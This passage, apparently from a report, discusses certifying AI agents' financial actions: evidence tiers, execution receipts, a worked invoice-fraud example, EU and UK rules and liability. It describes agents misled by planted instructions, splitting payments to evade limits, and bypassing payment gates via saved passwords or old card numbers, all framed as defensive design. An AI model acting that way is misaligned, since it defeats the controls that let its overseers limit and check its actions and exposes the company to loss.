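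A certificate this detailed could leak confidential information. The paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A fund could prove to an outsider that a trade kept it within its exposure limit without disclosing its holdings. For a company paying its own suppliers, restricting who can read the certificates is probably enough.

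### How much evidence each action needs

Few actions need all ten parts. Liu Yanglet and colleagues describe six tiers, C0 to C5, but don't say which parts each tier needs. The last column lists parts that fit their description of each tier.

| Tier | Kind of action | Example in accounts | Parts it should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | No outside effect | Sorting copies of invoices | None; a log entry is enough |
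| C1 | Low-risk information | Telling a clerk when an invoice is due | Agent and source, in brief |
| C2 | Research or a claim to a client | Reporting a client's supplier costs | Agent, principal, source and computation |
| C3 | Access to sensitive data or tools | Reading suppliers' bank details | Agent, principal, purpose, source, policy and privacy |
| C4 | Regulated or irreversible action | Releasing a payment | All nine parts before execution, then conformance |
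| C5 | Systemic risk or very high liability | Moving most of the company's cash | The same as C4, with approval from a senior or outside reviewer |

The scale does not depend on the amount of money involved. A 12-euro payment is as irreversible as a large one, so it also belongs in C4. This need not slow the payment, since a program can produce most of the certificate's parts and a standing approval can cover small bills.

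A program outside the agent should assign the tier according to what the action can cause. For example, changing a supplier's account number can redirect every later payment to that supplier, so it should require the same checks as a payment, even though it might look like routine access to a sensitive record, which would be C3.

### Why the certifier needs a memory

To enforce a rule that depends on earlier actions, such as the 20% cap on a sector, the certifier must store information about them. How much it must store varies widely.

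| Rule | What the certifier must remember |
|---|---|
| Pay no more than 250,000 euros a day | A running total |
| Obtain approval before paying | Each approval and exactly what it covers |
| Never pay an invoice twice | A table of paid invoices |
| Use only confirmed account numbers | The records that link each number to its confirmation |
| Be able to explain old payments | Past certificates and the policy versions behind them |

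Liu Yanglet and colleagues measure a memory's capacity by the logarithm of the number of states it can reach. A total between zero and 250,000 euros, counted in cents, has 25,000,001 possible values, which fit into only 25 bits, but the certifier can't do with much less. If it rounded the total to the nearest thousand euros, it could not distinguish 201,800.00 euros from 201,800.01. A payment of 48,200 euros would bring the first total to exactly 250,000, which is allowed, but would take the second over the limit by a cent. The certifier would have to give the same answer in both cases, so it would either approve a payment that breaks the limit or refuse one that is allowed.

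The memory must also include certificates that the agent has not yet used. Suppose the agent has paid 210,000 euros and proposes two payments of 30,000 at the same time. Either would bring the total to 240,000, but both would bring it to 270,000. When the certifier approves the first, it should set aside 30,000 euros of the daily limit before it considers the second. If the limit applies to the whole company, the total must also include payments by clerks and other agents.

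Liu Yanglet and colleagues want certifiers to keep a history of the policy too, because an auditor may ask whether a payment was allowed at the time or whether it would be allowed now. If the company lowers its single-payment limit to 40,000 euros in January, a 48,200-euro payment made in December was still properly authorised, but an unused certificate for the same amount would need a new check.

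### A receipt tested at the moment of use

A certificate with ten parts explains why an action is permissible. Tang and colleagues propose a narrower receipt, which a gate uses to check whether this exact action is authorised now. Their system, SAGE-Fin, has separate gates for messages to customers, trades and changes to risk rules. A fixed program first turns the agent's proposal into a structured request that states the type of action and the evidence that action requires. The receipt for that request has eleven fields. The paper doesn't cover supplier payments, so the invoice entries below are an adaptation.

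| Field | For the invoice |
|---|---|
| Receipt type | Permission to pay |
| Issuer | The company's certifier |
| Subject | The company's bank account |
| Hash of the structured request | A code for the request to pay this invoice |
| Hash of the exact instruction | A code for the message to the bank |
| Scope | Supplier payments in euros |
| Cap | 48,200 euros |
| Hash of the policy | A code for today's payment rules |
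| Time of issue | 10:00 |
| Expiry | 10:15 |
| Conditions that must still hold | The invoice is unpaid and the day's total leaves room |

When the agent presents the receipt, the gate runs these tests:

1. The receipt is of a type the gate accepts, and a trusted issuer really issued it.
2. It has not expired.
3. The program builds the structured request again from current information, and the hashes of both the request and the instruction match the receipt.
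4. The subject, scope and policy match.
5. The listed conditions still hold.
6. The requested amount is within the receipt's cap and within the cap that applies at that moment.
7. No essential evidence is missing, and the action has no forbidden effect.

Rebuilding the request means a change in circumstances can invalidate a receipt even if the instruction is identical. For example, the fifth test fails if a clerk pays the invoice between 10:00 and 10:10, even if the agent's message to the bank stays the same.

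Tang and colleagues call missing, expired or otherwise unusable evidence "coverage debt". Some debt blocks the action, and some only reduces what the agent may do. If a trade has a fresh price but no estimate of slippage (the gap between the expected price and the one the trader gets), SAGE-Fin allows only a simulated trade. If information about a customer's fee tier is too old, the agent may point the customer to a general page but not quote a fee. How quickly evidence goes stale depends on its type, and the paper gives seconds for the status of a blockchain and minutes for a list of fees.

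The current cap is the strictest of several limits:

*A*<sub>now</sub> = *A*<sub>base</sub> ∧ *A*<sub>evidence</sub> ∧ *A*<sub>state</sub> ∧ *A*<sub>market</sub>

The symbol ∧ means "take the stricter". The four terms are the normal limit for this type of action, the limit given the available evidence, the limit given the state of the account, and the limit given market conditions. Because the strictest limit applies, nothing can make up for missing evidence. In a risk score that adds up points, an excellent trading signal could outweigh a missing approval.

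If the gate blocks a trade, the agent can't send a substitute, such as a smaller trade, unless the substitute passes its own tests.

### Why reserving margin does not permit a trade

Margin is money that a trader must put up to cover possible losses. A broker's system may reserve margin for a planned order so that no other order can use it. The reservation shows that the money was available, but not that the price is still current or that the order is within the risk limits when the agent sends it.

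Tang and colleagues therefore divide receipts into types that cannot replace one another. Receipts for reserving a budget, collecting evidence or passing a test record progress, but only an execution receipt allows a trade to go ahead. In their prototype, a proposed trade in Apple shares had a budget reservation but failed final authorisation because the evidence was stale, its text included a promise of profit, there were no risk controls, and nobody had tested the strategy on data later than that used to design it. A small Microsoft trade passed with a cap of 0.5% of the portfolio, but the system refused it when the available risk budget ran out or the market came under stress.

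These cases are invented, and so are the 616 on which the prototype made every expected decision. Tang and colleagues wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so the result shows that the program follows its rules, not that the rules prevent harm. The set still shows what the later tests contribute, because a version that tested receipts only when it issued them approved 61 of the 587 cases that the full rules refuse.

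Only the gate for customer messages has run in production, at the digital-asset platform where the three customer-service failures occurred. A team independent of the developers reviewed it and was strongly positive about its usefulness, but the platform has released no figures. The gate for trades is still a prototype. Its guarantee depends on trustworthy clocks, data feeds and issuers, and on every trade going through the gate. It also keeps no list of used receipts, so one receipt could authorise the same instruction twice, which for invoices would mean paying the supplier twice.

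### Working through the 48,200-euro invoice

Suppose the company limits the agent to 50,000 euros per payment and 250,000 a day. On Monday the manager approves the 48,200-euro invoice, with the supplier's old bank account on file. On Tuesday an e-mail arrives with a new account number. The agent has already paid out 210,000 euros that day when it proposes to pay the invoice to the new account.

| Check | What the certifier finds | Result |
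|---|---|---|
| Single payment | 48,200 is below 50,000 | Pass |
| Daily total | 210,000 + 48,200 = 258,200, which is 8,200 over the limit | Fail |
| Approval | The manager approved a payment to the old account | Void for this payment |
| Bank details | Nobody has confirmed the new account | Missing |

A check on the amount alone would let the payment through, but the certifier rejects it because of the daily total. In Tang and colleagues' terms, the single-payment limit allows 50,000 euros, the remaining daily limit allows 40,000, and the unconfirmed account allows nothing, so the strictest limit is zero.

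The certifier should report every failure, not only the first. If it reported only the daily total, the agent might wait until Wednesday and send the same payment, which would then be within both limits. It might also split the invoice and pay 40,000 euros on Tuesday and 8,200 on Wednesday. The amounts would be within the limits, but the manager has approved neither payment.

To earn a certificate on Wednesday, the payment would need the following:

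1. An employee calls the supplier on a number the company had before the e-mail arrived, and records who confirmed the new account.
2. The manager approves the invoice again, this time with the new account number on the screen.
3. The certifier finds that the invoice is still unpaid, the goods have arrived and the agent's credentials are valid.
4. The agent has paid out no more than 201,800 euros so far that day.

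The certifier can then issue a short-lived certificate for a payment of exactly 48,200 euros to that account, and reserve the amount within the daily limit.

If the supplier instead says on the phone that it never changed its bank, the manager's approval from Monday still covers a payment to the old account, unless the approval has expired. The agent would have to propose that payment, which would also have to fit within what remains of the daily limit.

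### What EU payment law already requires

Banks in the EU already have to tie some approvals to one exact payment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), last amended in 2023 and still in force, governs "strong customer authentication". The payer proves their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code.

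For a remote payment, the bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The bank may accept a code only once, the protection that Tang and colleagues' prototype lacks. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has clarified that a bank may link the code to the amount and payee at any stage before the payer's final authorisation.

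This is a close precedent for an execution certificate, but it has two gaps that matter for invoices. First, the regulation refers to the identity of the payee, but invoice fraud pairs the right name with the wrong account, so a certificate should include the account number. Second, the code protects a payment only after the payer has agreed to it, so a manager who believes the thief's e-mail can produce a valid code for the wrong account.

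When a company pays many invoices in one batch, the authentication code must be specific to the total amount and the listed payees. On that wording alone, someone could swap the amounts for two suppliers, because the total and the payees would stay the same, although another provision requires banks to protect the payment details throughout authentication. According to a question submitted to the EBA, a single batch may contain thousands of account numbers. A program can check a list that long far more reliably than a manager can, so the certificate for a batch should pair every account with its amount.

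The regulation also allows banks to skip authentication in some cases:

- The payee is on a list of trusted recipients that the payer has created.
- The payment is a later one in a series with the same amount and payee.
- The payment is at most 30 euros, and the payer has made no more than 100 euros or five payments' worth of such transactions since the last authentication.
- The bank's analysis rates the payment as low risk, and its fraud rate and the amount are below set thresholds.
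- A company uses a dedicated corporate payment process that the authorities consider at least equally secure.

The last exemption may cover a company that pays its suppliers through such a process, so an invoice agent won't always need a code for each payment. The rule for trusted recipients is a good model for agents because paying someone on the list can be easy, but adding or changing a recipient requires full authentication. The rule for small payments depends on earlier payments, so a bank that uses it must keep track of them, as a certifier must.

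EU law has no special regime for payments that agents start. The law firm Osborne Clarke says that existing rules still apply, but that it is an open question what counts as valid authorisation when a customer delegates to an agent. It expects disputes to depend on whether the customer authorised the particular payee, amount and timing, and can show it. Another law firm, Freshfields (2026), adds that payment companies must decide how to verify an agent and check that its payments follow the payer's instructions. An execution certificate could supply some of this evidence, but neither firm suggests that it would replace legally required authentication.

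The 2018 rules are due to change, but the Council of the EU's compromise text for a new Payment Services Regulation keeps strong customer authentication. Member states would have to set the maximum fine for breaching those provisions at 10% or more of a company's annual turnover. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. As of early November, Parliament had yet to hold its second reading, so the 2018 rules still applied.

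### Rules that need judgement

The invoice is an easy case because its rules mostly concern numbers, names and dates. Many financial rules are less precise. For example, an investment must suit the client, a price must be fair, and a bank must look into transactions that seem suspicious. A critic could reasonably object that no program can check such rules and that a certificate would give a false impression of precision.

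The certifier can be a person. Suppose an agent proposes to put 15,000 euros of a retired client's savings into a bond fund. A program can check that the client's risk questionnaire is recent, that the fund falls within the permitted risk category and that the purchase doesn't breach an exposure cap. It can then escalate the proposal to a qualified adviser, who judges whether the client may need the money soon. If the adviser approves, the program can verify that the approval covers this fund and amount, and that the adviser saw the client's current file.

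Even numerical rules need judgement before a program can apply them. Tang and colleagues consider an instruction to block trading strategies when the drawdown, or fall from a peak, exceeds 5%. The instruction does not specify the period over which to measure the fall, which data to use, what to do if the data are out of date or how to undo a false alarm. Their system requires someone to settle these points, test the resulting rule on prepared cases and run it without enforcing it before an owner approves it for live use. People make these judgements once, in advance, and others can examine the result.

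The objection still has some force, because the first axiom assumes that every trace is either permissible or not. If two competent advisers disagree about whether the fund suits the client, there may be no definite answer, and then it is unclear what would make a certifier sound. The firm can instead use a checkable rule, that a qualified adviser must approve the purchase, but an unsuitable investment can satisfy that rule. Reviewers also make mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did.

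A certificate for such an action should therefore state who made the judgement and what evidence they had. A certifier can verify the statement "The adviser approved this purchase after reading the client's file of 3 December", but the certificate should present "This purchase is suitable" as the adviser's opinion.

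## Choosing who issues each certificate

Every certificate an agent needs is worth more when its issuer did not propose the action. Liu Yanglet and colleagues let the agent supply evidence, such as tool logs and draft proofs, but require a separate mechanism to decide whether the evidence is enough. The separation can be logical, as with a rule engine that runs as its own program, or institutional, as with an outside auditor.

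Logical separation helps when the agent makes a mistake or is misled by a fraudulent e-mail, because the rule engine never reads the e-mail. It does little if the accounts department controls both the agent and the rule engine and raises the payment limit to clear a backlog. Institutional separation guards against that, provided that whoever sets the limit doesn't benefit from reducing the backlog.

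A second language model may not be independent enough of the agent, because the same trick may work on both if they read the same e-mail. It is more useful when it uses other evidence, such as the supplier file and the record of phone calls.

The agent's owner also shouldn't be able to try other certifiers after one refuses a payment. Suppose ten certifiers each wrongly approve 5% of forbidden payments, independently of one another. An owner who tried all ten would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of getting a forbidden payment approved. A refusal should therefore stay attached to the payment until someone supplies new evidence.

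### Eight candidates

The table compares the candidates as they would typically stand in a case like the supplier's invoice.

| Candidate | What it can observe | What it gains from approving | How fast it can act | Who bears the loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business unit | Orders, deliveries and the supplier's history | Finished work and satisfied suppliers | Seconds with a program, hours with a person | The firm |
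| Independent risk or compliance function | The firm's rules and totals, but few details of each invoice | Very little | Days or weeks to review an agent | The firm |
| Agent's vendor | The agent's design and its failures at other customers | Sales | Weeks for each version | Mostly the buyer, unless the contract shifts it |
| Outside certifier | Whatever the audited company shows it | Fees and repeat business | Weeks or months | Mostly the buyer, unless there is a guarantee |
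| Payment network | The card, merchant, amount and registered agent | Transaction fees | Under a second | Depends on the network's rules |
| Customer | Their own wishes and account | The purchase they wanted | Seconds to days | The customer, unless someone refunds them |
| Human approver | Whatever is on the screen, plus anything they look up | A shorter queue | Seconds to hours | The approver's employer |
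| Public authority | Documents from firms and patterns across the market | Very little | Months | The firm and its customers |

The people who know most about an invoice usually want it paid. Someone in accounts may remember that a supplier hasn't changed banks in ten years, but also takes the supplier's angry calls when a payment is late. A compliance officer has the opposite bias, since a fraud could damage their career and a delayed invoice probably won't. A firm that relies on compliance to issue certificates should count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

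Vendors and outside certifiers can examine an agent more thoroughly than most buyers could. But a certifier paid by the vendor has a reason to keep the vendor happy, much as credit-rating agencies do when bond issuers pay for their ratings.

Customers know what they want and can authorise an agent to spend money, but they are in a poor position to certify that the agent is competent. They often don't know what protection they have. *The Mills Review* (Sheldon Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, reports that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice. Few of them realise that the formal routes to compensation will not apply.

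A firm can combine slow, neutral issuers with fast ones. The risk function can spend two weeks agreeing the payment rules, and a program can then apply them to each invoice in milliseconds. The program makes no new judgement about what the firm should allow, so its speed does no harm as long as the rules and data are right.

### How a weak certifier approves too much

A certifier can do its own job perfectly and still let through a payment that the policy forbids. Suppose the policy for paying an invoice has three parts, which cover the limits, the supplier's account and the manager's approval. The permissible traces are those that satisfy all three:

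*L*<sub>Π</sub> = *L*<sub>limits</sub> ∩ *L*<sub>account</sub> ∩ *L*<sub>approval</sub>

A small program that checks only the limits can be sound for *L*<sub>limits</sub>. But if the gate accepts the program's certificate as permission to pay, every payment within the limits goes through, including one to a thief's account. Whoever configured the gate made the mistake of treating a certificate for one part of the policy as a certificate for all of it.

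Buyers can make the same mistake with an outside audit. A security auditor may have tested whether outsiders can break into the agent, and a buyer may then cite the audit as evidence that the agent applies tax rules correctly.

Escalation only partly solves the problem, because a weak certifier may not recognise the cases it should escalate. For example, a program that only compares amounts won't detect that the bank account has changed.

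The gate should therefore decide which certifiers a payment needs. It can keep a list of who may certify each rule and up to what amount, and every certificate can name the rules it covers. The gate refuses the payment if any applicable rule has no valid certificate. In the example, the payment would need one certificate each for the limits, the account and the approval, even if a single program collects them.

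### Putting authority in first-line control

Many financial firms divide responsibility for risk among three "lines". The first is the business, which does the work and runs the everyday controls. The second is risk and compliance, which monitors and challenges those controls. The third is internal audit, which gives an independent opinion on the whole arrangement.

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, August 2026) proposes placing the power to authorise an agent's actions in the first line but outside the model, so that the model can propose any action but cannot authorise it. Inference, the process by which a model produces its answer, is probabilistic, while a payment system has to give a definite yes or no.

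For the invoice agent, the design would work as follows:

1. The board decides how much risk the company will accept. A committee approves a mandate with a scope, a ceiling and an expiry date.
2. The company registers the agent under a permanent identifier, with a stated purpose and a named human owner.
3. The agent writes a "financial action intent", a structured proposal that states the amount, the recipient, the payment route and other details.
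4. A separate program with fixed rules checks the intent and returns either a single-use token or a refusal, with a reason code in both cases.
5. The payment software acts only on a valid token for that exact intent.
6. The system keeps the evidence, so that compliance can monitor the decisions and internal audit can run them again.

The check in the fourth step is a function of seven inputs:

*C*(*I*, *G*, *A*, *P*, *Q*, *S*, *H*) → (token, *r*) or (refusal, *r*)

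*I* is the intent, and *G* links it to the agent's registration, its owner and the committee's approval. *A* is the mandate, *P* the current version of the policy, *Q* a record of the quality of the input data, *S* the current state of the accounts, and *H* any human approval that the rules require. The reason code is *r*. The system stores the model's own explanation to help people diagnose problems, but does not use it as an input to the decision.

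Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 invented cases, 12 in each of four areas: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Each area had two legitimate actions, nine attacks, and one case in which the payment went through but the service never arrived. They compared three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Attacks accepted | Legitimate actions accepted | Undelivered services marked complete |
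|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Checks run in the software that coordinates the agent | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Authority separate from the model | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

The second arrangement blocked excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. In all four areas, it failed to stop five other attacks: an outdated policy, a planted instruction, a changed recipient, a changed payment route and a reused authorisation.

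The test involved no live language model, and the researchers wrote the attacks, the design and both weaker alternatives. It shows that the mechanism works as they intended, but not how often real attacks would succeed. Eight legitimate cases are also too few to estimate the rate of wrong refusals precisely. Even if they were a random sample of real payments, the true rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

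The researchers say a program can enforce a rule that two managers must sign, but people must judge whether the spending limit is sensible and whether the managers understood what they signed. A program can also verify who reported that the goods had arrived, but not whether the report is true. Some financial duties, such as getting the best price for a client or detecting market abuse, fall outside the design because they depend on judgement or on later comparison.

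A more basic objection is that the first line wants the payment to go through. The design only partly addresses this. Human approvers must be independent of whoever owns the mandate, and changing the rules requires the same separation of duties as moving money. Risk and compliance define or challenge the rules, and the technology department makes sure nothing bypasses the check. That division seems reasonable for a bank, but in a company where the finance director owns the mandate, appoints the approvers and can overrule compliance, the first line would still in effect be certifying itself.

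Gong and colleagues also examined what someone outside the firm can verify, using 1,193 payments on a public blockchain that machines can use to pay for online services. An observer could confirm the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount and the period of validity, but not whether an institution had approved the payment, whether an AI agent had started it or whether the service arrived. A card network can register agents, so it can vouch for the agent as well as the payment. It otherwise lacks much the same information, and only the buyer can confirm the reason for paying.

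### How well people catch errors

Even with the best display, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 24.2% of forbidden actions and 85.8% of legitimate ones. Firms often make a person the last certifier because they assume a human will notice what a program misses. The practical effect of these approval rates at work would depend on how rare forbidden actions are.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 10 are forbidden. At 33 seconds a decision, the approver would need just over nine hours to review them all. At those rates, the approver would let through about 2 of the 10 forbidden payments and stop about 141 of the 990 legitimate ones, so only about one refusal in twenty would be correct. An approver who finds that nearly every refusal was a mistake will probably start to refuse fewer payments.

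Training helps, but perhaps less than firms hope. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but still misclassified most of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

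Unlike someone reading a mammogram, a payments clerk approving an invoice can find a definite answer, for example by phoning the supplier. An approval step should require that kind of check whenever the risk justifies it, because a person who only rereads the agent's summary adds little new evidence.

The same reasoning applies to a second approver. If two people each miss 24.2% of forbidden payments and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 6%. Two people who look at the same misleading screen are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so the true figure would be higher. One approver who phones the supplier may well protect the company better than two who rely on the screen.

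### Why regulators hold the firm responsible

Regulators have mostly declined to let a certificate determine who is responsible. The most recent statement is from Britain, where the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether they built the AI system or bought it. The firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage them in real time and under stress.

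The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A firm should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liabilities that would create. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits.

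A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice. The FCA warns that AI may "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

The case for this position is strong. If a certificate ended a firm's responsibility, firms would look for the most lenient certifier. The firm chooses the agent, connects it to the accounts, sets its limits and can switch it off, and no outside certifier controls all of that. If the firm stays responsible, a customer who loses money also has one company to complain to, without having to work out whether the model, the vendor, the network or the auditor was at fault.

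Britain's Senior Managers Regime adds personal accountability by making named individuals answerable for their part of a firm. Mills argues that this matters most in a technological race, when a firm might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. A manager has more reason to slow down if they could lose their career than if shareholders would pay a fine.

The position is also easy to keep up to date. The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI and prefers to rely on existing frameworks, because the technology moves quickly. A detailed rule for certifying agents might be obsolete within a year.

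On this view, managers can use a certificate as evidence that they took care, but they still have to defend that claim. Under the Senior Managers Regime, they must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. Mills expects that checks before and after deployment could help them do so, including when someone else supplies the model. A manager with test results and a record of each payment's approval would be in a much better position than one with only a vendor's brochure.

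Holding the firm responsible is a weak method of control because it works mainly after the event, when a payment may be impossible to recover, and becomes harder to apply as people do less. Mills describes five roles in which a person operates the AI as a tool, collaborates with it, consults it, approves its actions or observes it. He finds that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three. When people only approve or observe, it may be hard to identify who was really in control, especially if the model has changed since anyone last examined it.

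An execution certificate addresses the first weakness by stopping a forbidden payment before it is made, and it may ease the second by recording who approved what. It is compatible with the regulators' position because the law still determines who is responsible for any payment the certificate allows.

### What the Mills Review asks for

Mills made his recommendations in July 2026, and the FCA is free to reject them. They are closer to a call for certificates than the FCA's own guidance is.

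The United Kingdom has no definition of an agent's identity and no register of the companies that operate agents. Mills writes that when an agent requests a payment, the bank cannot distinguish it from an impersonator. He recommends that the FCA consider minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers: valid instructions, a link between the agent's identity and its user, and a verifiable mandate. The mandate would have a stated scope and limits, and the user could revoke it.

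He also wants firms to be able to verify this authority in real time without asking the customer to log in again at each step. Current rules for sharing bank data assume that a person clicks "approve", which doesn't suit an agent that works for days or weeks. The bank would instead use an authority credential to check whether an action falls within a live mandate.

Mills sets out four ways to develop common rules. The FCA could write a protocol for trusted agents, build standards into its existing work on open finance (the sharing of customers' financial data with their consent), work with international bodies, or join other British regulators in a scheme for the whole economy. He recommends the open finance route but acknowledges that agents may spread before it is ready.

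He proposes that the FCA build a unit to assess AI models, so that it doesn't have to rely on what firms and vendors say about them. The unit should inform firms and supervisors "without becoming a certification function". That limit seems wise, because a regulator that had certified an agent would find it awkward to punish a bank for using it.

In March, the FCA said it would consider whether agents' payments need new or different regulation (Payment Expert, 2026). In remarks that Pinsent Masons quotes, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, lists consent for multiple transactions and liability for wrong ones among the biggest open issues. She also notes that existing frameworks were not designed with autonomous agents in mind.

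### The rules in other countries

**None of the regimes below requires a certificate for each action an agent takes.** Some require an assessment of the AI system before use, and others let the firm choose the method.

| Rules | Status | What they ask for | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's report for American brokers | Published December 2025 | Supervision, logs and human review | The broker |
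| American guidance on banks' models | Revised April 2026 | Nothing specific, because it excludes agents | The bank, by its own methods |
| Singapore's financial guidelines | Proposed November 2025 | Oversight by the board and controls in proportion to risk | The financial institution |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024, applying in stages | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems | For credit scoring, the provider itself |
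| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems | The provider or an outside body |

The 2026 annual report from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, covers AI agents for the first time. It warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give, and reason in so many steps that others can't trace the result. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists the monitoring that FINRA's report describes for generative AI, such as logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check for errors. FINRA's later *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. A broker could use certificates to address these concerns, but FINRA does not prescribe them.

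American banks have less guidance. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance to banks on managing model risk. The new text covers other kinds of AI, but generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope", as American Banker quotes it. According to a passage reproduced in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything left out. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, and that they would not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

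This affects banks' validation reports on their models. A bank can still validate an invoice agent in the traditional way, but this guidance no longer specifies what a sufficient validation would contain, so two banks could reasonably ask for very different evidence about the same agent.

In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that cover both AI agents and older kinds of AI. Boards and senior management would be responsible for AI risk, and institutions would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI and match its controls to its importance. In January 2026, the government published a separate, voluntary framework for agents, which recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. Of the documents compared here, this framework is the closest to the idea of an execution certificate, although a manager could meet its recommendation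 by simply clicking to approve.

The EU AI Act uses something like a certificate. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before putting it on the market, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. In finance, the high-risk uses include judging people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The list does not include agents that pay a company's suppliers. For credit scoring, the Act lets the provider do the assessment without an outside body, so the company that sells the system also declares that it conforms. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a firm should confirm the date before planning around it.

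Vietnam's law goes further for some systems. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment before use. An outside body must certify those on an official list, and the provider may assess the others itself. Even certification by an outside body covers the agent and not a particular payment.

### Who pays when the certifier is wrong

The regulators' position determines who is accountable to them, but contracts and guarantees can still shift the cost of a mistake to another party. Who bears that cost affects how carefully an issuer checks.

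Suppose a certifier earns a fee *f* for each approval and bears a share *s* of the loss *L* from a bad payment. If the chance that a payment is bad is *p*, approving it pays whenever *f* is greater than *psL*, that is, when

*p* < *f* / (*sL*)

Suppose a certifier earns a fee of 1 euro for approving a payment that could lose 48,200 euros. If it bears the whole loss, it should approve only if the chance of a bad payment is below 1 in 48,200. If it bears 1% of the loss, it gains from approving at any risk below 1 in 482. If it bears none, it gains from approving every payment, apart from the damage to its reputation.

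The formula also explains excessive caution. A certifier that bears the loss and earns nothing from approval does best by refusing every payment. Mills similarly predicts that if a bank can't tell who would bear a loss caused by a customer's agent, it will rationally ask the customer to confirm each step, and the agent will then save very little time.

When a thief tricks someone in Britain into sending a bank transfer, the rules already require the sending and receiving payment companies to split the reimbursement equally, up to £85,000. This gives the receiving company a reason to look closely at who opens accounts with it, which the sender can't do. Freshfields warns that a similar rule for agents could be expensive, because agents can authorise many payments quickly. The present scheme protects consumers, charities and very small businesses, so a larger company that paid a false invoice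 would normally have to absorb the loss or claim on its insurance.

Until the law is clearer, Freshfields suggests that financial institutions consider sharing the risk with agent developers by contract. A vendor that must refund part of each wrong payment has a reason to test for changed bank details. The contract must also comply with data-protection law, under which a supplier that goes beyond its instructions may become directly liable.

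The payment network American Express issues payment credentials to verified agents and protects cardholders' purchases made by registered agents. A network that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to register agents selectively and remove bad ones quickly, so its registration gives cardholders better evidence than a badge from an issuer that pays nothing when the badge is wrong.

The strength of that evidence depends on what the guarantee covers. A promise to refund purchases outside the customer's instructions encourages the network to record those instructions accurately. A guarantee that covered only stolen credentials would give the network little reason to check that agents buy what the customer asked for. Guarantees can also make customers careless, since someone who expects a refund may not bother to set a spending limit.

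Insurance has similar effects, up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that covers the first million euros of losses cares much more about ordinary mistakes than about a disaster that costs fifty million. Firms may not already be covered. *American Banker* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT which found that lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps.

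### Who should issue what for the invoice agent

For a company large enough to have its own risk function, the following division would give each decision to someone who can see the relevant facts and has a reason to get it right.

| Certificate | Who supplies evidence | Who issues it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent certificate | The vendor, outside certifiers and the accounts department | The risk function, with a named senior manager accountable | The risk function, or a program that detects a changed version |
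| Authority credential | The platform that runs the agent | An officer who may already commit the company's money, with a certificate authority or network to vouch for the agent's identity | The company, at any time |
| Execution certificate | The agent, the approval system, the supplier file and the bank's records | A program that accounts operates under rules the risk function has approved | The program, if circumstances change before payment |

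The program would issue most execution certificates automatically. When a supplier's bank account changes, the employee who phones the supplier and the manager who approves the payment should be different people, and neither should be able to change the program's rules.

A small company may have one bookkeeper and no risk function. Its bank or accounting-software provider could run the checks instead, and the owner could personally approve every new payee and change of account. The provider would gain from each payment that went through, so the owner should ask in advance who covers the loss if a payment goes to a thief.

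## Making the certificate bind at the moment of execution

Suppose the 48,200-euro payment receives its certificate on Wednesday, after an employee has phoned the supplier and the manager has approved the new account. The certificate protects the company only if the payment software will not act without one and the agent has no other way to send the money.

### Closing the other routes

An invoice agent may have several ways to get a payment made without going through the gate. It might find the bank password saved in a browser, use the accounting program's own connection to the bank, or read a company card number in an old e-mail. It could also change an account number in the supplier file and leave a clerk to make the payment. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every protected action pass through the check.

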